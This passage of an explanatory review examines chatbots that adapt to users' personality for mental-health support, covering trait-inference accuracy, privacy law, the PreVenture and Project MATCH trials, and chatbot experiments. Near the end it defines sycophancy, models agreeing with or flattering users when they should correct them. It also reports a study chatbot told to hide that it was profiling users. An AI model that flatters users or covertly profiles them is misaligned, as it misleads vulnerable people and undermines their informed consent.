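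A very outgoing student who gets the quiet manner might only find the chatbot dull. If the same personality estimate decides what help she gets, the chatbot might offer her solitary breathing exercises instead of suggesting she call a friend, which might have suited her better.

### A bad week or a lasting trait

Depression raises neuroticism scores, partly because the questionnaires include items about its symptoms. In the 60-item questionnaire that Yan and colleagues used, agreeing with "often feels sad" or "tends to feel depressed, blue" raises the neuroticism score. Depression can also lower scores for extraversion and conscientiousness, because someone exhausted by it may truthfully report having little energy and difficulty getting started on tasks.

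Temporary low mood complicates the accuracy studies. A person who feels low on the day may write sadly and also answer the questionnaire sadly, so a model that detects only the low mood will appear to have inferred neuroticism correctly. In the study by Peters and colleagues, the highest correlation for any trait in any condition was 0.64, for neuroticism, but the study used a single session, so we can't tell how much of that correlation came from mood. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the questionnaire after the distress had passed and measure symptoms of depression separately.

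Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, tried to separate states from traits by comparing three posts by each of 1,667 Reddit users in different forums. Software estimated 26 characteristics, including the Big Five, from each post. About 74% of the variation was between posts by the same person, and 26% was between people. They interpret the 74% as the effect of changing states, but their calculation cannot separate these from measurement error, which was probably large because their two methods of estimating the same characteristic had an average correlation of only 0.06. The 74% is therefore best read as an upper limit on the effect of state. Under either explanation, one piece of writing is a poor basis for a lasting profile.

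In the real counselling sessions that Yan and colleagues collected, two clients accounted for more than three-quarters of the sessions where Qwen's estimates were furthest off. Both described themselves as agreeable and open-minded, but in counselling they spoke with hostility about people close to them. The model may have described their behaviour in those sessions reasonably well but not how they usually are.

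A gentle reply may be right for the student who writes at one in the morning, even if the program mistakes her despair for neuroticism. But if the program stores that estimate, it may still be soothing her a month later, when she has recovered and wants practical help with her next exam. Worse, it might dismiss another desperate message as typical of a habitual worrier when it should alert someone. It would be safer to treat the estimate as a reading of her state that night and let it expire.

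Harry and colleagues also found that three language models gave nearly the same answers whichever psychological profile the researchers supplied. Collecting a profile therefore does not guarantee that the chatbot will use it sensibly, or at all.

### Traits inferred without permission

Peters and colleagues instructed their probing chatbot to make the conversation "not feel like an assessment" and never to reveal that it was evaluating the user. Participants knew they were in a study but not what it was for. They found the probing chatbot about as natural and pleasant as the one that was just getting to know them. Users of an ordinary app could not tell from how a conversation felt whether the operator was profiling them.

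A mental-health conversation can reveal much more than personality. In the most extreme case in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model correctly inferred 15 of 21 personal attributes from one conversation, including demographic, socioeconomic and clinical details. Removing names and addresses from the logs would not prevent a model from inferring these details.

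Trait estimates raise privacy concerns even when they are this unreliable. An advertiser or political campaign that targets a million people can profit from being right 58% of the time, although that isn't accurate enough for a chatbot helping a person in distress. According to Desmarais, Cögendez and colleagues considered the risk to any one individual small but warned of large-scale manipulation. Wrong estimates can also do harm, for example if an operator shares them with someone who believes them.

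The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats the automated evaluation of someone's behaviour, preferences or health as profiling. The operator needs a legal basis for profiling and must tell users what it does with their data and why. Health data have stronger protection, and a company that runs a counselling app will usually need the user's explicit consent to process them. Personality traits are not on the list of specially protected data, but a neuroticism score derived from messages about despair and sleeplessness may well reveal something about mental health. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the stronger protection covers data that reveal sensitive facts indirectly.

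Consent under the GDPR must also be specific and informed, so agreeing to chat about a failed exam is not consent to a personality profile. Users have the right to see their data and have errors corrected, but few will ask to see a personality score they don't know exists. The regulation restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, which might include withholding a treatment but are unlikely to include changing the chatbot's tone.

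HIPAA, the US federal health-privacy law, applies to healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, so many apps that people download for themselves fall outside it. State law may fill part of the gap. For example, California's consumer privacy act expressly counts inferences about a person's "psychological trends" as personal information.

Users may not find the practice acceptable even where it is legal. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) notes that earlier research had shown that models can infer personal traits from chats, but had not established when users would accept this for personalisation.

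### Asking the user

A chatbot could simply give users the ten-item questionnaire. Its scores correlate at 0.69 on average with those from a much longer, separate personality questionnaire, according to *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence and its application in psychotherapy*. By the formula above, that would put about 74% of people in the correct half, so one minute of direct questions would do better than any of the models did with whole conversations. The comparison somewhat favours the short questionnaire, because both it and the longer one rely on what people say about themselves. Asking is also easier to justify under the GDPR, which requires operators to collect no more personal data than they need for their purpose.

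A chatbot can adapt its style without knowing the trait by asking whether the user would like shorter messages, or whether they want to talk the problem through or try an exercise. It can ask again another day. A bad week would distort a questionnaire score just as it would an inferred one, whereas asking what would help tonight takes the user's mood into account. Given the practitioners' warnings about the 2022 design, a clinician may sometimes need to overrule the user's preference. When the student writes that she can't see the point of "going on", the chatbot should ask directly whether she is thinking of killing herself, rather than ask about message length, and bring in the counsellor on duty.

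## Matching help to personality when people deliver it: the PreVenture trials

The strongest evidence for tailoring help to personality comes from PreVenture, a school programme that aims to prevent alcohol and drug problems. Patricia Conrod, a psychologist at the University of Montreal, developed it with colleagues. Pupils fill in a questionnaire, and trained adults, rather than a chatbot, then teach them skills chosen to suit their traits.

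### Four traits and four versions of the course

*Personality-Targeted Interventions for Substance Use and Misuse* (Conrod, 2016) describes four traits that lead to heavy drinking or drug use in different ways. These traits are narrower than the Big Five, and each has its own version of the course.

| Trait | Meaning | Usual reason for drinking or taking drugs | What pupils practise |
|---|---|---|---|
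| Hopelessness | Negative, depressive thinking | To dull painful feelings and memories | Challenging bleak thoughts, as in CBT for depression |
| Anxiety sensitivity | Fear of the bodily sensations of anxiety, such as a racing heart | To calm down or fit in | Questioning catastrophic thoughts and avoiding less, as in CBT for panic |
| Impulsivity | Acting without considering the consequences | No particular reason; any opportunity will do | Stopping to think, as in CBT for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder |
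| Sensation seeking | A strong need for excitement | To get high | Noticing when the pursuit of fun backfires and finding other thrills |

Hopelessness and anxiety sensitivity would both tend to raise a person's neuroticism score, but they call for different exercises, so a chatbot that estimated only the Big Five could not easily choose which exercises to offer.

The screening questionnaire has 23 items. Schools invite pupils who score at least one standard deviation above the school average on any of the four traits. In the Montreal trial described below, 1,669 of 3,861 pupils (43%) qualified. Pupils who score high on several traits join the group for the trait on which they are furthest above average.

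Each group meets twice for 90 minutes. In the first session, pupils set a goal, learn about their trait and the risky habits that go with it, and break down a recent experience into bodily reactions, thoughts and actions. In the second, they learn to recognise and challenge thoughts typical of the trait. They discuss scenarios from local young people with a similar profile. Only one page of the 35-page manual that Conrod describes deals directly with alcohol or drugs.

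School counsellors usually lead the groups in Montreal. They take a three-day course and then receive at least four hours of supervision, according to CATIE, a Canadian health-information organisation. Edalati and Conrod (2019) report in *A Review of Personality-Targeted Interventions for Prevention of Substance Misuse* that the programme worked about as well when trained teachers led it as when clinicians did.

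### What happened to the pupils

Conrod's review covers eight randomised trials of PreVenture and closely related programmes, two of them with adults. The average effect was d = 0.47, or 0.43 if unreported outcomes count as zero. All eight trials relied on participants' own reports of their drinking and drug use, and only two compared the programme with another active intervention.

In the longest follow-up, *Effect of Selective Personality-Targeted Alcohol Use Prevention on 7-Year Alcohol-Related Outcomes*, Newton, Debenham and colleagues (2022) studied 438 Australian pupils with high trait scores from age 13 to 20. Seven schools ran PreVenture and seven gave their usual alcohol and drug lessons. Relative to the comparison group, the PreVenture group's odds of harm from drinking, such as getting into fights or neglecting responsibilities, fell by 19% a year (an odds ratio of 0.81). Odds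 are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. There was no reliable difference over the seven years in monthly binge drinking or hazardous drinking.

Over seven years, an annual ratio of 0.81 compounds to 0.81⁷, or about 0.23, which is the figure the researchers give for age 20. The effect is smaller in the pupils' raw answers. The share reporting some harm rose from 22% to 76% in the PreVenture group and from 11% to 83% in the comparison group, and the odds ratio between the final percentages is only about 0.65. Much of the estimated effect comes from the PreVenture group's higher starting point, and a group that starts unusually high may well rise more slowly even without the programme. Dropout was also heavy, with only 62 of the 202 PreVenture pupils answering the question about harms at seven years. At the start, 81% of the PreVenture group was male, compared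 with 36% of the comparison group, although adjusting for sex made little difference.

DB Recovery Resources' *Preventing cannabis and stimulant use* (2024) also reports fewer cannabis-related harms after seven years.

CoVenture, the Montreal trial, is larger and more recent. Psychiatric News (2025) reports that 15 schools ran PreVenture, with 705 high-scoring pupils, and 16 continued as usual, with 964. Researchers surveyed the pupils every year for five years. The figures in Padilla (2025), *Personality-focused program prevents adolescent SUD*, imply that a pupil's odds of screening positive for a substance use disorder grew almost fourfold a year in the comparison schools and about 2.6-fold in the PreVenture schools. News reports of the trial describe this difference in growth as a 35% reduction. In the fifth year, the odds were 21% lower in the PreVenture schools, and CATIE puts the benefit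 at one case prevented for every 52 pupils in the programme. A positive screen is not a diagnosis, and Conrod's team wants clinicians to confirm the disorders in future trials.

Lynch, Stewart and Conrod (2025), in *Selective Personality-Targeted Intervention and the Escalation of Substance Use During Adolescence*, looked at how often the same pupils used each substance. The odds of more frequent use grew 8% more slowly in the PreVenture schools for alcohol, 21% for tobacco and 25% for cannabis. For regular use of several illicit drugs, growth was 44% slower. But the PreVenture group started with higher odds of using several drugs, so the 44% figure needs the same caution as the Australian one. The researchers found no clear effect on opioid use.

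The results on mental health matter more for counselling, and they are mixed. Edalati and Conrod describe earlier trials in which PreVenture reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety. Padilla, however, reports no significant effect on anxiety, depression or overall mental-health difficulties in CoVenture. Halladay, Sunderland and colleagues (2024), in *Do school-based prevention programs impact co-occurring alcohol use and psychological distress*, found that pupils in PreVenture schools were much less likely to be both drinking and distressed after three years. This benefit did not appear in schools that added a general alcohol and cannabis course to PreVenture, so the finding may be fragile.

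### Separating the match from the help

PreVenture pupils received a skills course matched to a trait, while most comparison pupils received ordinary lessons. The match may have helped them, but three hours of CBT with a trained adult may also have helped, whatever their traits. To isolate the effect of matching, researchers have to give everyone help of the same quality and length, and randomly assign each person to the version for their own trait or a version for another. A sensation seeker in the mismatched group, for example, might be taught not to fear a racing heart. If the matched group does better, the match is the likely reason.

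Even that result could mislead a school, because mismatched help may be worse than a good general course. A school choosing between PreVenture and one course for everybody needs a trial with a third group that takes the general course.

Conrod and colleagues came close to this design in *Efficacy of brief coping skills interventions that match different personality profiles* (2000). They randomly assigned women with alcohol or drug problems to one of three 90-minute sessions. One taught coping skills for the woman's own personality profile, another taught skills for a different profile, and the third consisted of a motivational film and a supportive discussion with a therapist. Among the 198 women assessed six months later, only the matched session had reduced the frequency and severity of problematic use more than the film and discussion.

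That result alone does not show that the matched session worked better than the mismatched one. Conrod's review reports a difference of d = 0.47 between the matched and film groups for symptoms of dependence, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.84. If the mismatched session had a true effect of 0.3, a trial of this size would usually fail to detect it, and would be even less likely to detect the remaining gap of 0.17 between the two skills sessions. Because the film group received no general skills training, the trial also cannot show whether matching improves on a good standard course.

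*The efficacy of personalized psychological interventions in adolescents* (Li, Gleeson and colleagues, 2024) describes a later trial of matching to prevent depression. The researchers assessed whether each adolescent was at risk because of habits of thought or because of relationships, then assigned them to a programme that did or did not address that risk. The matched adolescents' depressive symptoms improved more, but only at the 18-month follow-up. This is encouraging for matching in general, though the researchers matched on specific risks for depression rather than on personality.

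Project MATCH, a US trial of treatments for alcohol problems, tested matching on a far larger scale. It included 952 outpatients and 774 people in aftercare, which follows more intensive treatment (Carbonari, Carroll and colleagues). The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three treatments: CBT; 12-step facilitation, which introduces people to the methods of Alcoholics Anonymous; or motivational enhancement, in which the therapist draws out the client's own reasons to change. The researchers had predicted which clients would do best in which treatment, so they could check each prediction without deliberately mismatching anyone.

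In *Matching alcoholism treatments to client heterogeneity* (1997), the Project MATCH Research Group reported that clients in all three treatments were drinking much less a year later, with little difference between treatments. Only one of the predicted matches, based on the severity of psychiatric symptoms, made a clear difference. Outpatients with few symptoms had more abstinent days after 12-step facilitation than after CBT. Motivation and the search for meaning also mattered, but only at some points in the follow-up.

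### Predicting who recovers and choosing a treatment

A trait can predict who will recover without showing which treatment suits whom. In these invented recovery rates, conscientiousness predicts recovery in both clinics but should affect the choice of treatment in only one:

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic 1, more conscientious clients | 70% | 60% |
| Clinic 1, less conscientious clients | 50% | 40% |
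| Clinic 2, more conscientious clients | 70% | 60% |
| Clinic 2, less conscientious clients | 40% | 50% |

Clinic 1 should give everyone treatment A, so it doesn't need to measure conscientiousness. Clinic 2 should measure it, because the better treatment there depends on how conscientious the patient is.

Researchers can express this as an equation:

recovery = a + b × trait + c × treatment + e × trait × treatment

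Here treatment is 1 for A and 0 for B. The coefficient b measures how strongly the trait predicts recovery under treatment B. The advantage of A over B for a given person is c + e × trait. The trait matters for choosing between them only if this advantage changes sign within the range of trait scores that real people have, which cannot happen if e is zero.

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Personality Traits and Their Associations with Mental Health Treatment Outcomes* (Bucher, Suzuki and Samuel, 2019) pooled 99 studies. People lower in neuroticism and higher in the other four Big Five traits generally had better outcomes, and agreeable people tended to form a better therapeutic alliance. A clinic might use these predictions to decide whom to check on more often, but they are no reason to offer introverts and extraverts different therapies.

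Matching improves outcomes only if different patients do better with different treatments. In Project MATCH, 12-step facilitation worked better than CBT for outpatients with less severe psychiatric symptoms, but neither was clearly better for those with more severe symptoms. Sending everyone to 12-step facilitation would therefore have worked about as well as matching on severity.

Anger, by contrast, produced the most consistent match at the three-year follow-up (Kadden, Carbonari and colleagues, 1998). Among the angriest third of clients, those who had received motivational enhancement were abstinent on about 76% of days, compared with 66% for those who had received the other two treatments. Clients low in anger did better with the other two.

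Motivational enhancement avoids confrontation, which may be why it suited angry clients. Research on reactance, a person's resistance to being told what to do, suggests something similar. *Adapting Psychotherapy to Patient Reactance Level* (Beutler, Edwards and Someah, 2018) pooled 13 controlled studies with about 1,200 patients. It found that highly reactant patients did better with less directive therapists, while patients low in reactance did better with more directive ones. The effect of a good fit was large (d = 0.79), but its size is less trustworthy than its direction because small studies often exaggerate effects and Beutler had promoted this kind of matching for decades.

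Unlike PreVenture, a therapist who adapts to a client's reactance can keep the exercises the same and change only how firmly they propose them. The therapist can also notice reactance as it happens. If a client dismisses two suggestions in a row, the therapist can stop making suggestions and ask what the client has already thought of trying.

### How much personalised treatment adds

Outside these programmes, researchers have personalised treatment more often by symptoms or preferences than by personality. In a meta-analysis of such treatments for adults, summarised by Li and colleagues, personalised therapy had a large advantage over no active treatment (d = 0.89) but a much smaller one over standardised therapy (d = 0.22). If scores follow a bell curve, 0.22 means that the average person in personalised therapy ended up better off than about 59% of those in standardised therapy, compared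 with 50% if personalising had no benefit. Most of the 0.89 probably came from having therapy at all, so PreVenture's effect shouldn't all be credited to matching.

Li and colleagues' own meta-analysis, of seven studies with 1,347 adolescents, gave almost the same result, d = 0.21. The agreement counts for less because their statistical model used the adult result as a starting assumption. With more neutral assumptions, the estimate changed little, but its range of uncertainty included zero. Treatments that clinicians adjusted to the individual had an advantage of 0.32. Sorting adolescents into groups and giving each group a set treatment, which is closer to what PreVenture does, had an advantage of 0.01, but this estimate is too uncertain to rule out much.

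Internet therapy is closer to a chatbot, but the evidence for personalising it is weaker. In *A systematic review on personalization of treatment components in IBIs*, Schaeuffele, Zagorscak and colleagues (2025) found 13 randomised trials that compared personalised with standard internet treatment. Personalised treatment produced better overall outcomes in only one. In that trial, 28 people with anxiety disorders chose their modules, the order of those modules and how they would receive support, and their anxiety fell more than that of 28 people on the standard programme. Yet their choices hardly differed from the standard programme, so the act of choosing may have helped them more than the content. That would favour letting users customise their treatment over having a system decide for them.

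Another of the 13 trials found no overall benefit, but among its more depressed participants, 50% recovered with tailored modules, compared with 17.6% with the standard version. The whole trial had only 79 people, so this result needs replication.

Small trials can easily miss a small benefit. Researchers need about 324 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.22. Schaeuffele and colleagues consider all 13 trials too small for this, but one had 1,089 participants, which should have been enough unless very many dropped out. That trial compared personal feedback from a human with automated feedback and found no difference in depression.

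Kraepelien, Forsell and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing individually tailored to disorder-specific internet-based cognitive–behavioural therapy*, compared tailored treatment with programmes for a single disorder at the same Stockholm clinic. Depression improved about equally, by d = 1.33 with tailored treatment and 1.35 with the depression programme. These figures compare patients before and after treatment, so they are much larger than differences between groups. For panic disorder, the tailored version looked worse, 1.11 against 1.47, although the difference just missed statistical significance. The researchers suggest that it may have spent too little time on exposure, in which people gradually face what they fear. The comparison was not randomised, but it points to a danger that a system tailoring content will leave out the exercise that works.

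### What a chatbot could borrow

A chatbot could give its users PreVenture's 23 questions, choose exercises from the matching manual and tell them which trait it was working on, as the group leaders do. Inferring personality instead of using the questionnaire would lose most of the benefit. The best rate implied by the 555 interviews is 58% of people placed in the correct half. If a wrong match does as much harm as a right one does good, a system with that accuracy would keep only 16% of the benefit of perfect matching (58% minus 42%).

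The trials support changing the exercises to suit personality, but they provide little evidence about using a livelier or quieter tone, which researchers have tested separately with chatbots. The participants were teenagers who might develop a drug problem, and most were not seeking help. The student who writes at one in the morning might well score high on hopelessness, but CoVenture provides no evidence that the hopelessness sessions would relieve her distress that night or the following month.

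PreVenture also depends on people in ways its manual doesn't capture. Pupils meet others with the same trait, and a trained adult can see who has gone quiet. According to CEBC, the workshops can take place online, but still with a trained facilitator. In two of the internet trials, more people completed treatment when a human wrote feedback on what they had written (26.9% against 15.5% in one, and 82.7% against 74.2% in the other). The comparison groups received automated feedback, so we can't tell whether people kept going because the feedback was personal, which a language model could also provide, or because a human wrote it.

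CoVenture handled serious distress separately from the matched course. At each of the five assessments, the researchers screened pupils in both groups, and school mental-health professionals offered counselling to those who reported significant distress and suicidal thoughts. Padilla reports that the researchers think this may have masked any benefit of PreVenture for mental health. A pupil's trait group also had no influence on whether a professional stepped in. A chatbot that adapts to personality could work the same way, connecting any user who writes about suicide to a human, whatever her profile.

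## Experiments with chatbots that adapt to the user

PreVenture's leaders change the lesson to suit the pupil. Researchers have also tested chatbots that change how they talk to suit the user, though in much shorter experiments and mostly without patients.

### A chatbot that copied its users' style

*The Adaptation Paradox* (Brandt and Wang, 2025) reports the most careful of these experiments, in which 162 US adults chatted for ten minutes with a companion chatbot meant for friendly conversation rather than treatment. Brandt and Wang preregistered the experiment, recording their predictions and analysis plan before collecting the data.

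Researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three groups. The first group's chatbot had no avatar, or picture. The second group chose an avatar from seven ready-made animals. The third described their own, such as "a wise old owl wearing reading glasses", and an image generator drew it.

The researchers also randomly assigned the chatbot's style. The static version had one instruction throughout, to be "helpful, friendly, and moderately formal". Before each reply, the adaptive version counted function words, such as pronouns, articles and prepositions, in the user's last five messages. It turned the counts into a new instruction, for example to be casual and sociable. Participants did not know which version they had. People who get on well tend to use function words at similar rates, and Brandt and Wang predicted that a chatbot could win people over by matching their rates.

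Contrary to expectation, participants who used the adaptive chatbot were less satisfied than those who used the static one (d = 0.35) and found their chatbot less personal. They also rated it as less adaptive, 3.74 against 4.14 on a five-point scale. If satisfaction follows a bell curve, the average user of the static chatbot was more satisfied than about 64% of those who used the adaptive one.

The harm is less certain than these figures suggest. The researchers compared seven outcomes, which makes it more likely that at least one would differ by chance. A strict correction for this lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.007, which the satisfaction result (p = 0.009) would narrowly miss. Trust, rapport and engagement did not differ reliably between the two styles. It is safer to conclude that copying brought no benefit than that it caused harm.

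Rapport, meaning a sense of connection, comfort and respect, averaged 3.96 among people who had designed an avatar and 3.53 among those who had picked a ready-made animal. Brandt and Wang attribute the difference to creative effort, since people tend to value things they have helped to make. But the group with no avatar scored in between and did not differ reliably from either, so the ready-made animals may have lowered rapport as much as the designed avatars raised it. The experiment also cannot show whether users benefit from choosing how a chatbot talks, because nobody was given that choice.

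The researchers suggest that the adaptive chatbot seemed incoherent, which would explain the result for style. Someone who is chatty one minute and formal the next is hard to get to know, and users may have had the same trouble with a chatbot whose instructions kept changing. The chat logs are compatible with this explanation. On average, the adaptive chatbot matched its users' function words no better than the static one did, although its match held steady while the static chatbot's declined. Users may therefore have experienced the shifts in tone without the chatbot writing much more like them. The questionnaire included a question about whether the chatbot's style was consistent, which would have tested the explanation directly, but the paper doesn't report the result.

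The experiment was very different from counselling. The participants were not patients, they discussed everyday topics, and they met the chatbot only once. The chatbot copied their wording and did not estimate their traits. If incoherence was the problem, a chatbot that kept to one manner for an introvert might avoid it, but one that revised its estimate after every message might not. The student who writes at one in the morning could be unsettled if a warm chatbot turned brisk because she had started giving one-word answers.

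### Letting users set the manner

Brandt and Wang advise designers to limit how far a chatbot's style can shift and to consider giving users a control for adjusting it. In *From Fixed to Flexible*, 60 people had eight such controls, with labels such as "vibrancy", "neuroticism" and "subservience". They set the controls before each conversation and could change one at a time during it. Participants valued being able to adjust the chatbot and reported greater trust in it.

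Participants wanted the chatbot to be engaged, helpful and decent in every task, and a designer can meet those wishes without knowing anything about the user. However, the tasks were invented. For the emotional one, participants imagined they had dreamed of being chased through their old school by a giant talking sandwich, which is a poor substitute for real distress.

In *Customizing Emotional Support* (Zheng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), 22 people with moderate to high loneliness built their own chatbots over seven to ten days, writing a description of the character and choosing a voice and an avatar. Some wanted a character to lean on, while others wanted an intellectual companion or a reflection of themselves.

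When Zheng and colleagues asked what was missing, participants suggested that the chatbot could learn about them from their online activity, surroundings and emotional state. They also wanted help customising it. Some people who like to choose a chatbot's features may therefore still welcome one that infers what they need, provided they have asked for it. The researchers studied what people would build and did not test whether it made them feel better.

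### Twenty people and two versions of Carebot

The most favourable result for personality adaptation comes from Carebot, a counselling chatbot at the University of Washington. According to a conference abstract, *Building Personality-Adaptive Conversational AI for Mental Health Therapy* (2024), 75% of users felt comfortable discussing any sensitive topic with the version that adapted to their personality, compared with 45% for the version that did not.

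In a master's thesis by Jaiswal (2024), *Development of Personality Adaptive Conversational AI for Mental Health Therapy Using LLMs*, 20 people briefly tried both versions and then answered an online survey. Fifteen (75%) were comfortable with the adaptive version and nine (45%) with the other. The thesis reports only these totals, not how many people were comfortable with just one version, so readers can't tell whether the difference is statistically significant. It would be if six people were comfortable only with the adaptive version and nobody only with the other (p = 0.03), but not if the numbers were seven and one (p = 0.07).

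The two versions also differed in more than personality adaptation. The simple one appears to be the group's older chatbot, which tried to recognise what the user wanted and fell back on GPT-3, an early language model, when it could not. Its replies did not connect with one another. The adaptive version used Llama 2, a newer model from Meta, and could draw on earlier parts of the conversation. Almost anyone would prefer a chatbot that remembers what they just said. Users praised the adaptive version for "more human responses" and anonymity, neither of which requires a personality estimate. Isolating the effect of adaptation would have required two versions with the same model and memory, only one of which used a personality estimate.

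That estimate was itself doubtful. Carebot's software scored each message on the five traits, and Jaiswal reports that it identified the main trait with 96% accuracy. Its accuracy had been only 41% before the developers balanced the data by duplicating and modifying sentences typical of the rarer traits. The number of test sentences rose at the same time from 64 to 505, which suggests that copies of the same sentences were in both the training and the test data. If so, the software may largely have been recognising sentences from its training data. Many of the sentences also resembled questionnaire items, such as "suffer from others' sorrows", rather than messages a distressed person would write.

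The software also did badly on negative messages. To compensate, the developers reversed its trait scores whenever a second program classed a message as negative. People often write to a counselling chatbot because something is wrong, so this correction would apply to much of what they say, and the student's despair could reverse her whole profile.

In Jaiswal's survey, 20 people tended to prefer a newer chatbot to an older one. This supports a more modest claim than Jaiswal's conclusion that adapting to personality is a critical feature for mental-health chatbots. Half of the participants had a history of mental-health problems, but nobody measured their symptoms. The prototype was open to the public even though it had no filter for harmful replies.

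### A rule for each trait

A chatbot that has estimated someone's traits still needs rules for responding to them. The 2026 system that estimates the Big Five at every turn bases its rules on the Zurich model of social motivation, a theory about people's needs for security, stimulation and closeness. The chatbot offers extra comfort to anxious users and new ideas to open ones. It is lively with extraverts, warm with agreeable people and more structured with conscientious ones. Where the rules conflict, security takes priority over stimulation, which keeps the chatbot from answering worry with worry. The developers chose these rules on theoretical grounds and have not shown that they help users.

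In a test of the system, GPT-4 played both the user and the chatbot in 20 conversations. Half the simulated users had one extreme personality and half had its opposite. Another version of GPT-4 judged whether each reply met the user's "personality needs". All 60 adaptive replies passed, compared with 5 of the 60 ordinary ones.

We can learn little about counselling from such a lopsided score. The judge had the user's profile, and the adaptive chatbot was instructed to serve the profile it detected, so the test mainly measured whether the chatbot followed instructions. The ordinary replies were about as relevant as the adaptive ones, and the judge gave both sets full marks for emotional tone.

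When the developers tried more realistic mixtures of traits, the system identified only 58% of them correctly. Models from three other companies still rated the adaptive replies higher when both chatbots answered identical messages. Two independent people checked some of the trait estimates but did not rate the replies. No patients took part, and the developers did not test the system's response to a crisis.

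### Simulated caregivers and four talkative chatbots

Simulated users are poor evidence that a chatbot helps, but they can expose faults in what it writes. *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo, 2026) used a language model to play seven caregivers who had each just learned that a close relative had dementia. Each caregiver's profile gave a low, medium or high score for ten characteristics: three of the Big Five traits, four ways of coping, resilience, confidence in one's ability to cope, and reactance. The profiles did not describe how such a person would talk.

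The researchers first checked whether the profiles could be recognized from the conversations. Four language models read the dialogues without seeing the profiles and estimated the ten characteristics. When GPT-4.1 played the caregivers, the average of the four estimates correlated with the profiles at 0.78.

That is far better than 0.25, the best result models achieved on the 555 real interviews, but the task was easier. One model wrote dialogue to fit the profile, and similar models inferred the profile from that dialogue. A model told to score high on neuroticism may also express it more clearly and consistently than a real person with that trait would. And the correlation pools ten characteristics from only seven caregivers, so it does not show how well the method would rank several hundred people on one trait.

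Some of the information did not come from the personality profile. When Fonseca and colleagues removed the profile and left only the caregiver's situation and demographic details, the correlation was still 0.41. The estimates fell in the correct band (low, medium or high) 63% of the time with the profile and 53% without it.

The judges agreed least about reactance. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, a single judge's reliability was 0.49 for reactance and 0.87 for the Big Five traits. This is unfortunate for designers, because the evidence that therapists should adapt their manner to reactance is better than the evidence for most other characteristics. A chatbot may do better to notice, as a therapist can, when a user rejects its suggestions.

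In the main comparison, each caregiver consulted four chatbots, and GPT-5.4, a more capable model, judged the 28 conversations.

| Chatbot | Words written per word from the caregiver | Words per reply | Premature problem-solving per conversation | Crisis skills (0–36) | Fall in negative emotion (1–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.79 | 276 | 0.71 | 28.3 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.84 | 313 | 1.00 | 22.9 | 1.01 |
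| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.88 | 354 | 0.71 | 31.1 | 0.23 |
| Mistral Medium | 3.26 | 587 | 4.29 | 19.6 | 0.51 |

All four chatbots wrote more than the caregivers did, and all four sometimes offered solutions before exploring the situation. On average, Mistral Medium did this more than four times per conversation, and the other three did it once or less. Acute stress narrows attention and makes new information harder to hold in mind, so crisis counsellors listen and calm the person before they give advice. Someone who has just heard that her husband has dementia may be unable to take in 300 words about care plans, even if the advice is sound.

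The chatbots avoided some worse mistakes. The judge found no case in which they rushed past an emotion, and they rarely overstepped their role.

Chatbots are not always wrong to write more than the user, since people often type one line because they want a paragraph back. The researchers also did not compare the chatbots with human counsellors doing the same job in writing. Premature advice is harder to excuse, but the counts of it depend on a single language model's judgement of one kind of crisis. Fonseca and colleagues want clinical psychologists to rate a sample of the conversations too.

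### Better listening or better tailoring

A developer could instruct a chatbot to write less and to ask before advising, without knowing anything about the user's personality. If this helped every user even slightly, it could do more good on average than matching the chatbot to inferred traits. If perfect matching had a benefit of d = 0.22, the advantage of personalised over standard therapy in the meta-analysis of adults, a chatbot with the best accuracy from the 555 interviews would achieve only 16% of that benefit, or about 0.035.

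Better listening seems likely to meet such a low standard, but the simulation does not prove it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best score for crisis skills but the smallest fall in the caregivers' negative emotion. With seven caregivers, the researchers could not detect a reliable difference in emotional change between any of the chatbots. The emotions were also only one model's estimates, based on text that another model wrote.

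Differences between the caregivers explained 45% to 56% of the variation in emotional change, more than the choice of chatbot did. This means that some caregivers calmed down more than others, whichever chatbot they consulted. It is not evidence for tailoring, which helps only if different people do better with different chatbots, as in the second of the two invented clinics. Each caregiver talked to each chatbot once, so the researchers could not distinguish such a pattern from chance.

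A therapist has to listen to choose the right exercise, so listening and tailoring are not always alternatives. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in the journal *Computers in Human Behavior: Artificial Humans* in which psychologists scored a chatbot's sessions on a scale used for human therapists. The chatbot could hold a basic therapeutic conversation and showed remarkable empathy, but it struggled to adapt specific CBT techniques consistently to the individual.

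Adapting a technique in this way is different from matching a personality. With the student who failed her exam, a CBT therapist would first find out what the failure means to her. If she is convinced that her parents will disown her, the therapist might examine the evidence for that belief with her. If she has been revising until three every morning, her sleep may need attention first. An extraversion score would not help the therapist choose between these approaches.

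Asking first also makes a timely handover more likely. If the student writes "I can't see the point of going on", a short, direct question from the chatbot might prompt her to explain what she means while the counsellor can still reach her, whereas 300 words about sleep may never do so.

### The missing trial

No randomised trial appears to have tested whether matching a chatbot to people's Big Five traits reduces their symptoms. The experiments so far have measured satisfaction, trust or comfort, or have used ratings from another model. Users may rate a chatbot highly just because it agrees with them, so none of these measures can replace measuring recovery.

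A trial of matching based on inferred traits would need nearly 13,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit, if the true benefit were 0.035. With the ten-item questionnaire, which would put about 74% of people in the correct half, the benefit would be about 0.11 and each group would need roughly 1,400 people. It would therefore make sense to test matching with a questionnaire first, and to work on inferring traits from conversation only if matching helps.

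## When adapting to the user becomes agreeing with the user

The psychiatrist who warned against a "people pleaser" was describing what researchers call sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users when it should correct or challenge them. Many chatbots now store a profile of each user and use it in later conversations, so researchers can measure whether having more information about a user makes a model agree with them more.

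### A profile placed before the question

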